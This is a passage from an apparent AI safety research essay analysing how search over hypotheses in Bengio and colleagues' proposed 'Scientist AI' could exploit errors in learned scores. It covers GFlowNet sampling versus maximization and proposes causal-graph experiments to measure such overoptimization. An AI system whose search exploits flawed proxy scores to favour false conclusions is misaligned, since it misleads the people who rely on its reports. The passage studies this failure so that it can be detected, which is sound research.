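New data can refute a false hypothesis too. Suppose each new observation favors T over F by half a bit on average, and the network scores these observations correctly. Ten observations would cancel F's five-bit lead, and 20 would make T 32 times as probable as F. The protein experiments are the closest precedent, because laboratory tests exposed bad sequences that AlphaFold2 had rated highly. But if the network also overestimates F's likelihood on the new data, F could keep its lead.

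The system would also help choose the experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes training one network to estimate how much an experiment would reveal, and another to generate experiments that score highly on this estimate. The estimate is another learned score that search could exploit. If the system already assigns F a probability near 1, it may also assign little value to an experiment that would refute F.

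The strongest reply is that Scientist AI is meant to average over hypotheses rather than pick the highest-scoring one. Sampling avoided most of this problem in machine translation, where random samples were rarely empty even when the empty translation was the most probable one. In the example above, T is 200 times more common than F among the raw proposals, so F would barely affect an unweighted average. But a GFlowNet learns to sample hypotheses in proportion to their scores. If training succeeded, the system would propose F 32 times as often as T, and F would get 97% of the weight.

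Averaging works better when the error is small. If F led T by only 0.1 bits, taking the best would return F whenever both were present, while averaging would give F 52% of the weight. But averaging can do worse than taking the best if many hypotheses share an error. If 1,000 variants of a false theory each scored three bits below T, taking the best would return T, while averaging would give the variants a combined weight of over 99%.

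Users could also reintroduce maximization by asking the system for the single best explanation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that developers can adjust GFlowNets to act as approximate optimizers, and that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization.

### Measurements that would test the predictions

Causal graphs, which show which variables directly affect which others, would make a good test. Five variables allow 29,281 possible graphs without cycles, and six allow about 3.8 million. Under standard statistical assumptions, a computer can calculate the exact posterior probability of each graph. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports that GFlowNets can already approximately sample causal models from the posterior in narrow domains.

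Researchers could train a network to score graphs, have it search over increasingly many graphs, and record two quantities for the top-ranked graph at each search width. The first is the graph's internal score minus its exact score, in bits, after aligning the two scales on a random sample. The second is the graph's exact posterior probability. If the difference grew as the search widened, that would support the prediction about search width, and a falling posterior would show overoptimization. If the difference stayed flat until the search had covered every graph, the prediction would be wrong for that network. Running the same search with exact scores would distinguish errors in the score from failures to propose good graphs.

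To test for shared errors, researchers could randomly reassign the network's errors among the graphs. The average error would stay the same, but similar graphs would no longer tend to have similar errors. If a beam search that keeps several candidates then loses the best graph less often, shared errors were causing part of the harm. Researchers could also test the effect of search depth by building graphs one link at a time, and the effect of unfamiliar data by leaving some types of graph out of training.

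Testing the prediction about correction requires comparing networks that start out identical. Researchers could leave one fixed, retrain one on exact scores for its top-ranked graphs, and retrain another on its own outputs. They could also train an opponent to propose graphs that the fixed network overrates. Comparing the graphs it proposes with those found by an ordinary search would show how much difference an opponent makes.

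Tests on small problems may make a network look better than it is if it can memorize most of the answers. For larger problems, researchers could generate plenty of data from a known hypothesis and count how often a false hypothesis outranks it as the number of proposals grows. Bengio and colleagues list testing their measure of overconfidence as future work. That test would be more informative if they calculated the measure separately for ordinary proposals and for those ranked first in searches of different sizes.
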